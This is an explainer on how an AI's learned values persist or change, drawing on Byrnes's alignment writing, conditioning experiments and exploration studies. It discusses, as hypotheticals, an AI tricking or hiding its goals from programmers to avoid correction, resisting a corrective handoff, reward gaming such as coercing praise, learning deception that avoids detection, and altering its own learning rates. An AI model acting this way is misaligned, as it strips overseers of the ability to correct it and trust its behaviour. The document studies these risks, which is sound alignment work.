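In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats to fear a noise by following it with an electric shock. He then presented the noise together with a light and gave the same shock. When he later switched on the light alone, the rats hardly reacted. Rats trained with the noise and the light together from the start did learn to fear the light. The first group's earlier learning about the noise had prevented them from learning about the light, which psychologists call blocking.

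The usual explanation is that animals learn when something surprises them. The rats already expected a shock when they heard the noise, so the shock didn't surprise them and they learned nothing about the light. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this idea as a formula in 1972. In their model, the animal adds up the values of everything present to make one prediction, then uses the difference between that prediction and the outcome to adjust each of those values. This is the same value update as in the flattery example, except that several concepts share one error.

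To see how blocking could work in an AI, suppose its designers give it a reward of 10 whenever it fixes a user's problem. Early on, it understands little about the problems but notices that rewards arrive when users thank it, and "being thanked" reaches a value of 10. Later it forms a better concept, "the problem is solved", which starts with a value of 0. In its experience so far, the two have always occurred together.

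The next time it fixes a problem, it predicts 10 + 0 = 10 and receives 10. The error is zero, so neither value changes. The same thing happens on the thousandth occasion. With a learning rate of 0.1 for each concept, different histories would leave the AI with these values in the end:

| History | "Being thanked" | "Problem solved" |
|---|---|---|
| The AI learns "being thanked" fully, then meets both together | 10 | 0 |
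| "Being thanked" has reached only 8 when the better concept appears | 9 | 1 |
| The AI learns both together from the start | 5 | 5 |
| As in the first row, but the designers then raise the reward to 14 | 12 | 2 |

All four AIs predict their rewards perfectly, but they differ in how much they value a repair that doesn't work when the user thanks them for it. The AI in the first row values it as highly as a real repair, although it now has the concept it needs to tell the two apart. It learned that concept too late for any reward to be credited to it, so the result doesn't depend on foresight or a wish to resist correction.

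The last row shows how the protection can end. When the reward changes, the error returns and the late concept gets some of the credit. Kamin found something similar in rats, which did learn about the light if he made the shock stronger when he added it.

A more useful correction would separate the two concepts. Suppose the designers stop rewarding thanks without a repair but still give 10 for a repair that earns thanks. The first time the AI is thanked without a repair, it predicts 10 and gets 0, so the value of "being thanked" falls to 9. On the next real repair, it predicts 9 and gets 10, and both values rise by 0.1. If the two kinds of case alternate, "problem solved" overtakes "being thanked" after 16 of each. In the long run, "problem solved" approaches 10 and "being thanked" approaches 0.

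Blocking is therefore not strict lock-in, because the early value gives way once thanks and repairs stop coinciding. Until then, the rewards don't favour one concept over the other. But someone has to notice that thanks and repairs can occur separately and supply cases where they do. An AI that likes being thanked might have little reason to look for such cases itself.

By the same reasoning, the diamond concept in Turner's story keeps its place only if no newer concept predicts the rewards better. If the trainers make systematic mistakes, a concept that captures those mistakes will reduce the prediction error and gain value, just as "say what the user believes" gradually displaced honesty in the chatbot example. Blocking can therefore fail to preserve a good early value when the rewards are faulty, and can preserve a bad one that happens to predict them well.

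It is uncertain how far this applies to a brain-like AI. A neural network may combine concepts in more complicated ways than addition, and animals don't always show the effect. In 2016, Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 failed attempts to reproduce it.

### Protecting a goal on purpose

An agent with enough foresight would not have to rely on a quirk of learning to keep its values. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect their goals from change, whatever those goals were. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the risks of AI, argued that preferences about consequences are stable by default in an agent that can reflect on itself. The AI that tricks its programmer so that it can go on trying to cure cancer is following this logic, which has six premises:

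1. The agent cares about how the world will be at some later time.
2. It judges every plan by the values it has now, including plans that would change those values.
3. It can foresee that certain events, such as particular rewards, would change them.
4. It expects that, with different values, it would do less to bring about what it now wants.
5. It can prevent the change at a cost smaller than the expected loss.
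6. It has no other value that counts strongly enough in favour of the change.

It follows that the agent will prefer to prevent the change.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* defends the second premise against the objection that the altered agent might be perfectly happy. It gives the example of a man who has spent years on a nuclear disarmament project and desperately wants it to succeed. Someone offers him a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He turns it down because his contentment would do nothing to prevent a nuclear war, which is what he cares about now.

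Explaining a mistake in the reward function to the agent may not help either. *The technical alignment problem* borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens tell humanity that they created us and meant us to eat our children, and offer to install the missing gene. Even if they could prove this, people would fight them off. A brain-like AI might likewise understand exactly what its designers meant to write and still prefer the values that the faulty reward function gave it.

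The argument is strongest for goals about the distant future. Suppose an AI gives itself a 50 per cent chance of finishing a ten-year project with its present values, but only 10 per cent if a correction changes them next month. Avoiding the correction would raise its chance of success by 40 percentage points, enough to justify considerable effort. If the project ends tomorrow, next month's correction can't affect it. An AI that mainly cared about how it was behaving now, such as whether its current answer was honest, would also have less to gain from protecting its values from later change.

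Designers might therefore try to build an AI with no long-range goals. Byrnes doubts that this would help much, because such an AI would get little done and a less cautious company would soon outcompete it. He also rejects the opposite extreme, that a powerful AI must care only about future outcomes, since people care about both outcomes and conduct and have still built science and a global economy.

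The third premise requires an agent that understands its own training, and Turner's diamond story suggests how an AI could gain that understanding without being taught. He imagines a person who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby. If she can't foresee that walking past the bag will make her want some, she will wrongly predict that she will leave the house without eating any. An AI that learns to predict its surroundings also has to predict its own actions, which depend on its values. As its predictions improve, it should learn which situations activate which values and how rewards change them.

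Once it knows this, it might act to limit its own value updates. Byrnes points out that people have little experience of directly limiting updates to their own values, because brains are much harder to alter than software. An AI could also plan around its programmers. Just as someone who suspects the cafeteria will be closed packs a lunch, an AI that suspects its programmers will edit its goals might hide them. If it did, programmers watching for bad behaviour would not see any to correct.

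But an agent with several values may have no single goal to protect. In Turner's story, training also teaches the AI to value power, because power helps with many tasks, and continued training keeps strengthening that value. This threatens the diamond shard's influence on the AI's decisions. The AI has to work out how to become more capable without coming to care less about diamonds, a problem similar to the one its designers face with it. Turner expects it to succeed because it can inspect and copy itself, but this is a guess, since nobody has built such a system.

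Byrnes treats goal preservation as a very strong default rather than a certainty. An agent might be unable to prevent a change it doesn't want, and the sixth premise can fail, as it seems to when people welcome changes in their own values. Whether designers should hope for goal preservation depends on which values the AI has when it begins to preserve them. An AI that already cared about people would keep faulty rewards from changing that, but one that had learned to care about being thanked would resist correction.

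The timing of a correction therefore matters. Byrnes expects that an AI early in training will be too incompetent to interfere with updates to its values, so its designers can correct it whether or not it would approve. Later it will be able to interfere, so by then it needs to be corrigible, meaning willing to let its designers inspect it, correct it or switch it off. He calls this transition a "terrifying handoff" because the AI has to acquire that willingness from the same training that it will soon be able to resist.

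## The view that it depends on which value updates the design allows

Designers can to some extent decide in advance which of an AI's values later training may change, which makes the handoff less frightening. The AI in the earlier example lost its liking for flattery because its learning rate stayed at 0.1, and it would have kept that liking if the rate had fallen fast enough. Engineers choose the learning rate, and they could also set it to zero for certain values or in certain situations and leave it alone elsewhere. On the third view, then, how long a brain-like AI's early values last is partly an engineering decision.

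Byrnes set out this view in August 2025 in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He presents it as a way to compare existing proposals and admits that he has no solution of his own.

Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI's world-model must keep learning, because an AI that couldn't find out how things work would achieve little. He finds it less crazy to stop value updates at least some of the time, though the AI might lose some skill. It could still work out a plan without changing what it wants, but habits probably depend on value updates, since a habit is roughly a liking for a step that has worked before. He suggests letting such likings form while keeping them too weak to outweigh the values that matter for safety.

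### Too much sculpting and too little

Byrnes likens value updates to sculpting. In *Reward Function Design*, he notes that he made up the terms "over-sculpting" and "under-sculpting". In over-sculpting, updates continue until the agent's values fit the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's flaws. In under-sculpting, updates stop and early values stay, including any that further rewards would have corrected.

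Suppose designers reward an AI whenever people give it good feedback. At first it earns the feedback by doing good work, but later it realises that it could kidnap people's families and demand praise. The threat would bring reward, so the better the AI's value function predicts reward, the more attractive the plan becomes. If designers rewarded signs of happiness instead, the AI would have a reason to alter people so that they show more of those signs. Byrnes invites readers to propose any reward function meant to support human well-being and offers to explain how an AI could game it.

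*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) gives some mathematical support for this pessimism. In its terms, a substitute reward is unhackable if raising the average score on the substitute can never lower the average score on the true reward. Imagine a robot that should clean a kitchen and a bathroom, but whose reward function counts only the kitchen. If the robot can only always clean or never clean each room, the substitute is unhackable, because switching from never cleaning the kitchen to always cleaning it cannot reduce the number of clean rooms, even if the robot stops cleaning the bathroom.

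The robot may also act at random. If it cleans both rooms on half of all days, it scores 0.5 on the kitchen, the substitute reward, and averages one clean room a day, the true reward. If it instead cleans only the kitchen, on six days in ten, the substitute reward rises to 0.6 but the true reward falls to 0.6. The paper proves that if an agent may behave in any way, including at random, a substitute that ranks behaviours differently from the true reward can be hacked unless one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem shows that harmful ways to raise the score exist, but not that a particular AI will find them. Limits on value updates are an attempt to keep an AI's values from drifting towards them.

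Values can also go wrong because they aren't updated. An AI that has worked only for honest customers might learn to value doing whatever a customer asks, and then help a fraudster. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a value that worked in training leads the agent to act badly in a new situation.

A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that an AI can have both problems at once, even though the two terms suggest that designers could aim for a middle ground. For example, the AI might hold on to an early liking for praise while also learning to exploit a loophole in how its designers count finished jobs.

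### Stopping all updates at a set time

The simplest limit would be to set the learning rate for all values to zero after a certain amount of training. Engineers may stop training ordinary neural networks early for a similar reason. A network that learns to recognise dogs tends to pick up general features of dogs first and accidental details of its training photographs later, so stopping early can keep the features and avoid the details. If good values resemble the general features and loopholes resemble the accidental details, an AI could learn the good values and stop before it learns the loopholes. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, sketched a related hope in 2020, although he relied on noise in the training data rather than a stopping time.

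Byrnes thinks this is too crude, because he doubts that good values come first. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Neither is obviously simpler, since both require the AI to keep track of what other people believe. But when the AI gets caught, somebody immediately and visibly gets annoyed. He is therefore fairly sure that the AI would learn the bad version first, in which case no stopping time would be early enough.

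Byrnes still held this opinion in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which he published on 8 July 2026. There he considers an AI that wants a particular person's approval. He doubts that its designers could let it first learn to win approval by being honest and then stop the updates before it discovered deception, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

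Another reader objected that a highly capable AI would mislead people mainly because deception served its other plans, not because it had learned to dislike getting caught. Byrnes replied that both could happen, just as a runner may avoid stubbing her toe because she has a marathon coming up or because it hurts. If the reader is right that deception would mainly serve other plans, stopping updates would help even less, since an AI can keep inventing deceptive plans after its values stop changing.

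### Installing one value and capping its rivals

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes suggests that designers might write a good value directly into the value function instead of waiting for one to form. He begins with a person who becomes a moon enthusiast after their greatest idol announces that the moon is awesome. This one changed value affects many of the person's choices. They collect moon-themed trading cards, might volunteer for a lunar mission and would certainly oppose a villain who planned to blow up the moon.

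His proposal for an AI goes roughly as follows:

1. The AI learns about the world, including human language, until it has a concept of human flourishing.
2. The designers find the part of its network that represents this concept. They might start by seeing which neurons become active when someone in a video speaks the words.
3. They give the concept an extremely high value.
4. They let the AI's older values fade while it acquires new ones for steps that are useful to human flourishing, such as recharging its batteries.

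The 2025 post adds a safeguard that changes the update rule so the installed value can never fade and no other value can become comparably strong. The AI could still acquire new likes and dislikes, but only up to a limit.

A cap on each rival may not be enough. Byrnes's simplified model treats the value of a plan as a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it, with weights that depend on how the AI is thinking about the plan. Suppose flourishing has a value of 100, harm to flourishing has a value of −100, and everything else is capped at 20. If harm gets a tenth of the weight and concepts at the cap get the rest, the plan scores −10 + 18 = 8, so the AI still likes it. The score turns negative only when harm gets more than a sixth of the weight, so an AI that barely noticed the harm might go ahead with the plan.

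The designers could also pick the wrong neurons. The ones that respond to the video may represent a person saying "human flourishing" rather than flourishing itself, so the designers would need to study what else activates them. Installing "I am being corrigible and helpful" would be even harder, because they would have to identify a moment when the AI is being sincerely helpful, and they can't judge sincerity from its behaviour alone. The AI also has to understand the chosen concept before it becomes willing and able to interfere.

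When Byrnes proposed the plan in 2023, he couldn't say whether it would lead to a good future, and he has since become more pessimistic. His main reason is that the meaning of "human flourishing" would shift as the AI learned, and he had admitted in the plan that he could only hope this would turn out well.

### Updating a social reaction only while somebody is present

A more selective limit would allow updates only in situations where the training signal is reliable. Byrnes thinks human compassion works somewhat like this. In a thought experiment, an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. If he presses it, an alien too far away for anyone on Earth ever to observe gets a speck of dust in its eye, and 100,000 people escape HIV infection. He presses it. The offers get worse each day. By the tenth day, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and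 get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would know if he pressed it.

An AI in a laboratory might face a similar series of temptations. It breaks a minor rule, nobody notices, and it gets what it wanted. If its reward function responds only to what the trainers can observe, value updates strengthen its desire to break rules undetected, and it goes on to break more serious ones. Byrnes wanted to know why his own values don't drift in the same way.

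Byrnes answers in part that the thought of suffering aliens is itself unpleasant, because his compassion drive produces a negative reward as real as the one from a stubbed toe. Genes can't build a detector for distant aliens, but they can build detectors for human faces, voices and touch, and Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor trains on those. While somebody is present, the predictor learns which thoughts go with people. When nobody is present, its learning rate drops to zero, but it still responds when the agent thinks about someone.

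A rough calculation shows why the pause would matter. Suppose the predictor's output runs from 0 (full confidence that a thought doesn't concern a person) to 1 (full confidence that it does), and that it is 1 when a woman thinks about a friend who lives abroad. Her detectors output 0 because they find no face or voice in the room. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no pause, each such thought would reduce the prediction by a tenth of its current value. After 20 thoughts it would be about 0.12, and the friend's troubles would hardly move her. With the pause, the prediction would stay at 1.

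The circuit is a hypothesis, and Byrnes calls his account of it oversimplified. A reader doubted that people are as kind as the thought experiment implies. The reader guessed that at least 1 to 5 per cent would keep pressing the button, and said that much good behaviour depends on the police and on people's need for one another. Byrnes agreed, but he uses human kindness only to show that such motives are possible, not common.

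His more important correction in the 2026 notes is that he was wrong to associate pausing updates with kindness in general. He refuses Omega's later offers because his reward function responds to the right thing, his belief about whether the aliens are happy. Pausing updates by itself produces phobias and aversion to risk. A pause could therefore preserve compassion in an AI that already had it, but it would also leave a callous AI callous.

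### A prediction that confirms itself

In Byrnes's account, the pause ends when somebody walks in, and the predictor can then learn from its mistakes. A predictor that triggers the reaction it predicts, as in a lasting fear of harmless spiders, may never learn this way, because its error stays at zero however high the learning rate is.

Byrnes says such fears are what the blogger Scott Alexander called "trapped priors" in 2021. A trapped prior is an expectation so strong that it shapes the experience that should have corrected it.

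This kind of lock-in can happen by accident. Engineers might copy such a circuit because it lets an AI react to people it can't see, and find later that some of the AI's reactions no longer change with evidence.

The circuit also complicates the distinction between fixed drives and learned values, because the predictor is learned but helps determine the reward. If designers corrected the code for a drive but not its predictor, the AI might keep receiving partly mistaken rewards.

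### When concepts change

A value that stops updating is still attached to a concept, and that concept can change as the AI learns more about the world. Byrnes calls this the major danger of under-sculpting. A lesser danger is that the outcome is hard to predict, because the values that last may depend on the order in which the AI encountered things, or even on the random numbers used to initialise its network. With an AI that maximises reward, designers can at least read the reward function and ask which strategies would score well.

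Suppose an AI values helping people and meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist whom it could argue out of his faith. Doing so would help him in some ways but not in others, so the AI's concept of help gives no clear answer. A person in the AI's position would think about the case from several angles, consulting her social drives each time, until her feeling about it settled. An AI without such drives might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its concept of help with more precise concepts that it doesn't value, and become indifferent to people.

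Byrnes suspects that people underestimate this problem because the concept of "human flourishing" misleadingly seems to cover any case. The phrase is largely a synonym for "good", so when people ask themselves whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own drives and decide whether they like it. An AI that had only learned the concept would instead be matching patterns.

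Some researchers hope to find a concept precise enough to survive any change in the AI's understanding. Byrnes doesn't think this is obviously doomed. But the concept would also have to be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting the world from other, more dangerous AIs. He knows of no concept that meets all three requirements.

Readers replied that existing AI systems handle unfamiliar moral cases well. One guessed that Byrnes's moral judgements after a day's reflection would be closer to those of Claude 4 Opus, a language model released in 2025, than to those of most people. Byrnes attributes the models' performance to the human writing they imitate, which includes plenty of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a scenario that sounds bizarre may be familiar to them. He expects a brain-like AI to lack this advantage and face a future as foreign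 to its training as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. But the objection made him wonder whether he had been thinking about the illusion wrongly.

Researchers also disagree about how bad the results would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect an AI that makes philosophical mistakes or a future that is good but less good than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the more drastic outcomes, though he concedes he has no crisp argument for this.

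### The two dilemmas

By July 2026 Byrnes had condensed these difficulties into two dilemmas. The "visceral reaction updating dilemma" concerns an AI whose gut reactions come from labels, such as "honest" or "dishonest", that some part of the system attaches to its experiences. If the AI keeps learning from new labels, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant, allowing specification gaming. If it stops learning from them, its world-model still changes, and its old reactions gradually lose their original meaning.

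The "value drift dilemma" is about whether designers should lock in particular values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If they don't, nobody can work out what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking a value in rules out moral growth and makes the AI brittle. For example, an AI locked into the common values of 1700 might still accept slavery.

Byrnes describes repeatedly rejecting one plan because it allowed updates to continue, then rejecting the alternative because it stopped them, and concluding that the problem had no solution. He now regards both dilemmas as facts of life that humanity would face even if nobody could build such an AI. Where designers must choose, he mostly favours letting updates continue and leaving values open, which is how human societies already work.

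He gives two reasons to hope this could be safe. The AI he has in mind would first think about the dangers of more powerful AI and discuss the options with people, so some of the most disruptive technology would arrive only after it had begun this work. This helps only partly, since philosophical reflection alone could upset an AI's concepts. He also trusts the AI to use foresight to preserve the values important to it.

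Elsewhere in the notes, Byrnes tests this trust in an imaginary dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist describes an AI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible but also wants to respect social norms, and that might gradually nudge those norms until they permitted what it wanted. The optimist answers that human norms drift because nobody is in charge of them, whereas a single AI planning far ahead would see where its nudges were leading, and its respect for norms would give it a reason not to make them. This answer is plausible only if that respect is strong enough, and he grants that getting the balance right is an open problem.

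His position therefore combines parts of the other two views. He relies on continued updates to keep the AI's values meaningful and on goal preservation to keep the important ones safe.

A reader of the notes suggested a refinement, in which the AI would predict where a whole series of changes to its values would end and refuse those that led to something like torture. The AI would need decent initial values and some willingness to defer to people. Without that deference, it might use the same foresight to protect every accidental preference it had picked up early in training.

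### What the designers would have to know

The third view settles part of the dispute. The same agent could keep changing its values throughout life or become entrenched in its early ones, depending on its update rules, so neither outcome follows from the nature of learning. Evolution may have set such rules in animals too, for example by making some traits easier to shape in youth. The view also predicts that if a fully specified AI's value updates stop completely, its learned values will stay as they are, though their meaning may change.

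But it leaves designers with the harder problem of deciding which values to protect and recognising when the AI has acquired them. An honest AI and one that has learned only to seem honest may behave identically throughout training. With a test that could tell them apart, designers would know when to stop the updates. They could also build the test into the reward function, which would reduce the need to stop at all. But using it only to decide when to stop may be safer, because an AI rewarded for years for passing the test would have many chances to learn how to fool it.

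The designers also keep this choice only as long as the AI doesn't change its own code. Byrnes suggests that an AI might alter its learning rates or build a successor with different update rules. It might also give itself a way to inspect each value update and cancel it before it takes effect.

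## Does the agent keep meeting the experiences that would correct it?

Even an AI that never edits its own code has some control over how its values change, because it chooses what to do. When designers correct a drive, the correction changes a learned value only if the AI does something that the drive now rewards differently. In the flattery example, the correction worked because the AI kept flattering people. If a faulty drive had instead taught the AI to dislike something, it might have avoided that thing and never found out that the reward had changed.

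### Mistaken likings and mistaken aversions

Suppose an AI has a learning rate of 0.1 and does only things it values above zero. A faulty drive has taught it to like interrupting people (value +3) and to dislike admitting its mistakes (value −3). The designers correct the drive, so interrupting now brings a reward of −2 and admitting a mistake brings +2.

The AI keeps interrupting because it likes to, and each interruption moves the value a tenth of the way towards −2. After nine interruptions the value is just below zero and the AI stops. Nine admissions of a mistake would raise the other value to just above zero, since the numbers are the same with the signs reversed. But the AI never admits a mistake, so it never receives any of those rewards, and after a million opportunities the value is still −3.

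Engineers often make reinforcement learners try options that look inferior from time to time, which they call exploration. How much this helps depends on how often the AI explores and how often the opportunity arises:

| How often the AI tries what it dislikes | Opportunities needed for nine trials | With one opportunity a day | With one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No number is enough | Never | Never |
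| 1% of the time | About 900 | 2½ years | 75 years |
| 10% of the time | About 90 | 3 months | 7½ years |
| Every time | 9 | 9 days | 9 months |

Mistaken aversions can also form without a faulty drive if rewards vary by chance. Suppose an option brings +12 or −8 with equal probability, and an AI correctly values it at the average, +2. At a learning rate of 0.1, three bad results in a row lower that value to −0.71, and an AI that doesn't explore never tries the option again. A long enough run of bad results is certain to happen eventually. Good luck doesn't cause lasting errors in the same way, because an AI that overrates an option keeps choosing it and soon gets some ordinary results. At a learning rate of 0.01, it would take 23 bad results in a row to make the AI avoid the option, but every correction would also take about ten times as long.

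Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on a hot or cold one. They suggest that repeating whatever has worked can also make people and organisations seem averse to risk and change, which observers usually put down to temperament or culture. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) extends the argument to learners that choose a disliked option less often instead of dropping it. These learners also correct their overestimates more reliably than their underestimates.

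### When giving up is the best policy

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) shows that even a perfect reasoner may not escape this trap. In its model, a seller must choose between two prices without knowing how many customers will buy at each. The seller makes the best possible use of every sale and cares about future profits, though somewhat less than about present ones. Even so, the seller may settle permanently on the worse price.

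A simplified case shows why. A shopkeeper's old price brings in a profit of 5 from every customer. A new price would bring in 10 from each customer who buys, but she doesn't know whether 60 or 40 per cent would buy, so the average profit per customer would be either 6 or 4. She thinks the two equally likely at first, and her discount factor is 0.9 per customer.

1. Let p be her current probability that the new price is the better one. Trying it on the next customer earns her, on average, 2p − 1 more than the old price would. This is a loss if p is below a half.
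2. The trial might also teach her something. At best it would reveal the whole truth, and if the new price were better she would then gain 1 from every later customer. With discounting, those gains are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The information is therefore worth at most 9p.
3. Adding the two gives at most 11p − 1, which is negative once p falls below 1/11. From then on she is right not to try the new price.
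4. Each refusal multiplies her odds by 2/3, and each purchase multiplies them by 3/2. If refusals ever outnumber purchases by six, p is about 0.08 and she goes back to the old price. Selling at the old price tells her nothing about the new one, so she never returns to it.

If the new price really is better, the chance that refusals will at some point lead by six is (2/3)⁶, or about 9 per cent. The shopkeeper therefore has at least that chance of abandoning the better price for good, even though she reasons perfectly throughout. A more patient shopkeeper, with a discount factor of 0.99, would persist for longer, but by the same calculation she would still have at least a 0.8 per cent chance of giving up wrongly.

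The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes the agent keeps trying every action forever, and Rothschild's result means a sensible agent often won't. More intelligence would not fix this. But the shopkeeper's decision is right only because she believes her customers' habits are fixed. If she knew they sometimes changed, she would have a reason to test the new price again.

### Animals that never find out

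In 1953 the psychologists Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a buzzer sounded, to avoid the shock that followed. They then repeatedly sounded the buzzer without a shock, which usually reduces an animal's fear. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reports that the dogs kept jumping at the buzzer long after the experimenters had switched off the shock for good.

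The update rule explains part of this. A dog that jumps expects to be safe and is safe, so there is no prediction error. Because it never stays, it never learns that staying is safe too. But these dogs had heard the buzzer without a shock, so a lack of experience can't be the whole explanation. Krypotos and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that avoidance can continue without fear.

Rats of the Wistar-Kyoto strain, which avoid shocks almost perfectly once trained, show something similar. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning* points out that a rat that always avoids the shock cannot notice that the shocks have stopped. But even after these rats had begun to avoid less by the end of a session without shocks, they avoided again on the first trial of the next session. Housing them in pairs, which made them less anxious, sped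 up the decline within a session but did not stop them from avoiding on the first trial.

Other animals do eventually stop avoiding a danger that has gone. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that received a shock about ten seconds after a light came on, at first with no way to avoid it. The experimenters then opened an escape route and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals left faster and faster, and they kept leaving for many more trials. After 270 trials, they were staying past the time when the shock used to come. In the paper's model, each escape carries a small penalty. An AI that avoids admitting mistakes by saying nothing might face no such penalty, so its aversion could last longer.

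Forcing the experience on an animal may not work quickly either. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats learned to avoid shocks by moving to a platform when they heard a tone. The experimenters then blocked the platform and played the tone without shocks for four days. Rats trained for 20 days and rats trained for 8 days froze equally at first, but the 20-day group froze more at the end. Those rats had also spent longer learning that the tone meant a shock, so the difference may not come from avoidance itself. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports no effect of avoidance training, but its rats had only two days of it, and longer training might still matter.

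### False aversions in a bean game

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) studied the same problem in people with a computer game called BeanFest. Players had to survive by eating beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. Good beans gave a player 10 units of energy and bad beans took 10 away, but players had to eat a bean to find out which kind it was. In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each. Afterwards they correctly classified 77 per cent of the bad beans but only 61 per cent of the good ones.

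To test whether bad experiences are more memorable, the experimenters ran a version with 208 students and points instead of energy. Half the students saw a bean's effect only if they accepted the bean. The others also saw what a rejected bean would have done, and they learned about good and bad beans equally well. The students in the first experiment had therefore lacked information about the good beans, not the ability to remember it.

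In another experiment, 75 students each read a note, apparently from a successful earlier player, that described round beans with few speckles as either good or bad. For some students, the note was false. Those who wrongly believed the beans were good ate them and lost energy, and by the fourth such bean they were avoiding them as often as students whose note had correctly warned them. Most of those who wrongly believed the beans were bad left them alone. This group had not caught up after 15 opportunities, and in the final test it did much worse on these beans than any other group. Among students for whom the beans were in fact good, those who had eaten them more often generally judged them more accurately later (the correlation was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match).

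These were opinions about imaginary food, formed within one session, so they are much shallower than a value such as honesty. The false warning also had to be convincing. In an earlier version with a milder note, half of the players initially acted on it, and only they showed the effect.

The experiments also suggest that aversions spread. When an unfamiliar bean was equally similar to good and bad ones, students judged it bad more often than good, even if they had seen the effect of every earlier bean. In life, a person who dislikes one thing might therefore also avoid similar things and miss experiences that could have corrected her.

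The most relevant result for AI comes from a neural network that the same group trained on the 36 beans. When it learned from every bean, it classified all of them correctly. When it learned only from the beans it "ate", it still identified nearly all the bad ones but only 70 per cent of the good ones. Learning only from the beans it chose was enough to give the network false aversions, even though it had no built-in human sensitivity to bad news.

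### Why children learn more

Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used a similar trap to compare age groups. Players decided whether to put blocks on a machine. A good block made the machine show a happy face and earned a sticker or a star, while a bad block lost the player two. The blocks had spots or stripes, in black or white, and only one of the four combinations was bad. If that was white stripes, a player who lost two stars on a white striped block might conclude that all white blocks were bad, and would then never try the white spotted block that would have proved her wrong.

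Most adults fell into the trap. In the first study, only 10 per cent of 42 adults learned the true rule. Another study asked 45 adults and 64 children aged four to seven to predict what each of the first four blocks would do. Children and adults made similar predictions, but the children were more willing to try blocks they expected to lose on. Adults tried such blocks about 6 per cent of the time, six- and seven-year-olds about 28 per cent, and four- and five-year-olds about 76 per cent. The youngest children were the most likely to learn the true rule but won the least, finishing with 8.75 stickers on average against the adults' 11.16 stars.

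In the last study the experimenters chose which blocks each player saw:

| | Saw all four kinds of block | Saw only three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Four- and five-year-olds who learned the true rule | 59% | 16% |
| Adults who learned the true rule | 43% | 6% |

The blocks people saw affected their learning far more than their age did, and the remaining difference between age groups was not statistically significant. The adults in the earlier studies had mostly lacked the right evidence because they were unwilling to risk a loss to get it.

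That willingness looks more like a drive than a skill, so designers might be able to build it in. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AI may need a curiosity drive early in training. If the drive weakened later, as it seems to in people, the AI's early aversions could become hard to correct even though its learning rate had never fallen. A permanently strong curiosity drive would have its own risks. A child lost two stickers for choosing a wrong block, but an AI that was curious about deception or other people's bank accounts could do real harm. Broad experience also may not teach general lessons, since the children did not reliably apply the rule to blocks of a new colour.

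### How far a life shakes the jar

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes accepts that learned patterns could get stuck in principle, but he expects that a long life will dislodge most of them by "shaking the jar". His argument is most convincing for changes that people do not choose. A woman who hates olives may lose her job, find another in Greece and have to eat the olives her hosts serve. She then gets information about a food she had rejected, as the bean players did about rejected beans.

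But people also choose friends, jobs and towns that suit the tastes they already have. Fazio and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Plant and Devine in which people who were more anxious about meeting a Black partner were less likely to come back for the meeting. Those who stayed away missed an experience that might have changed their minds.

A person can change in so many ways that some improvement is nearly always possible, and even the reader who thought one lifetime too short for all this shaking did not claim that people get completely stuck. But upbringing influences where a person starts, and the reader suggested that early experience might fix a person's ideas of ego and identity as well as their language.

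A lifetime might be too short to find the best combination of habits by trial and error. If a woman could have or lack each of 30 habits, there would be more than a billion possible combinations, and 80 years contain only about 29,000 days. She wouldn't have to try every combination, because she could improve one habit at a time. But if a change helps only alongside several others, she may never discover it.

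Byrnes and his reader could both be right, about different values. At a 1 per cent exploration rate, a mistaken aversion to something people meet every day would take about two and a half years to correct, while an aversion to something they meet once a month would take 75 years. Lifelong reshaping therefore describes everyday habits and manners better than it describes responses to rare situations.

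### Avoiding an experience on purpose

The agents discussed so far avoid things because they expect little reward from them. An agent may also avoid something because it expects too much reward. Byrnes says in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", and it is a form of goal preservation.

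Byrnes avoids smoking because his innate drives might well reward it. Unlike the cat on the stove, he need not be making a mistake, and better information about cigarettes would not change his mind.

Deliberate avoidance has to be thorough, however. Suppose smoking has a value of −1 for someone, but his first cigarette would bring a reward of +20. With a learning rate of 0.1, that cigarette would raise the value to +1.1, and he would then want to smoke. If he tried disliked things at random 1 per cent of the time, he would slip after about 100 opportunities on average. To prevent this, he would have to suppress his random exploration or avoid parties where people offered him cigarettes. An AI protecting a value in this way would likewise need to control its surroundings as well as its actions.

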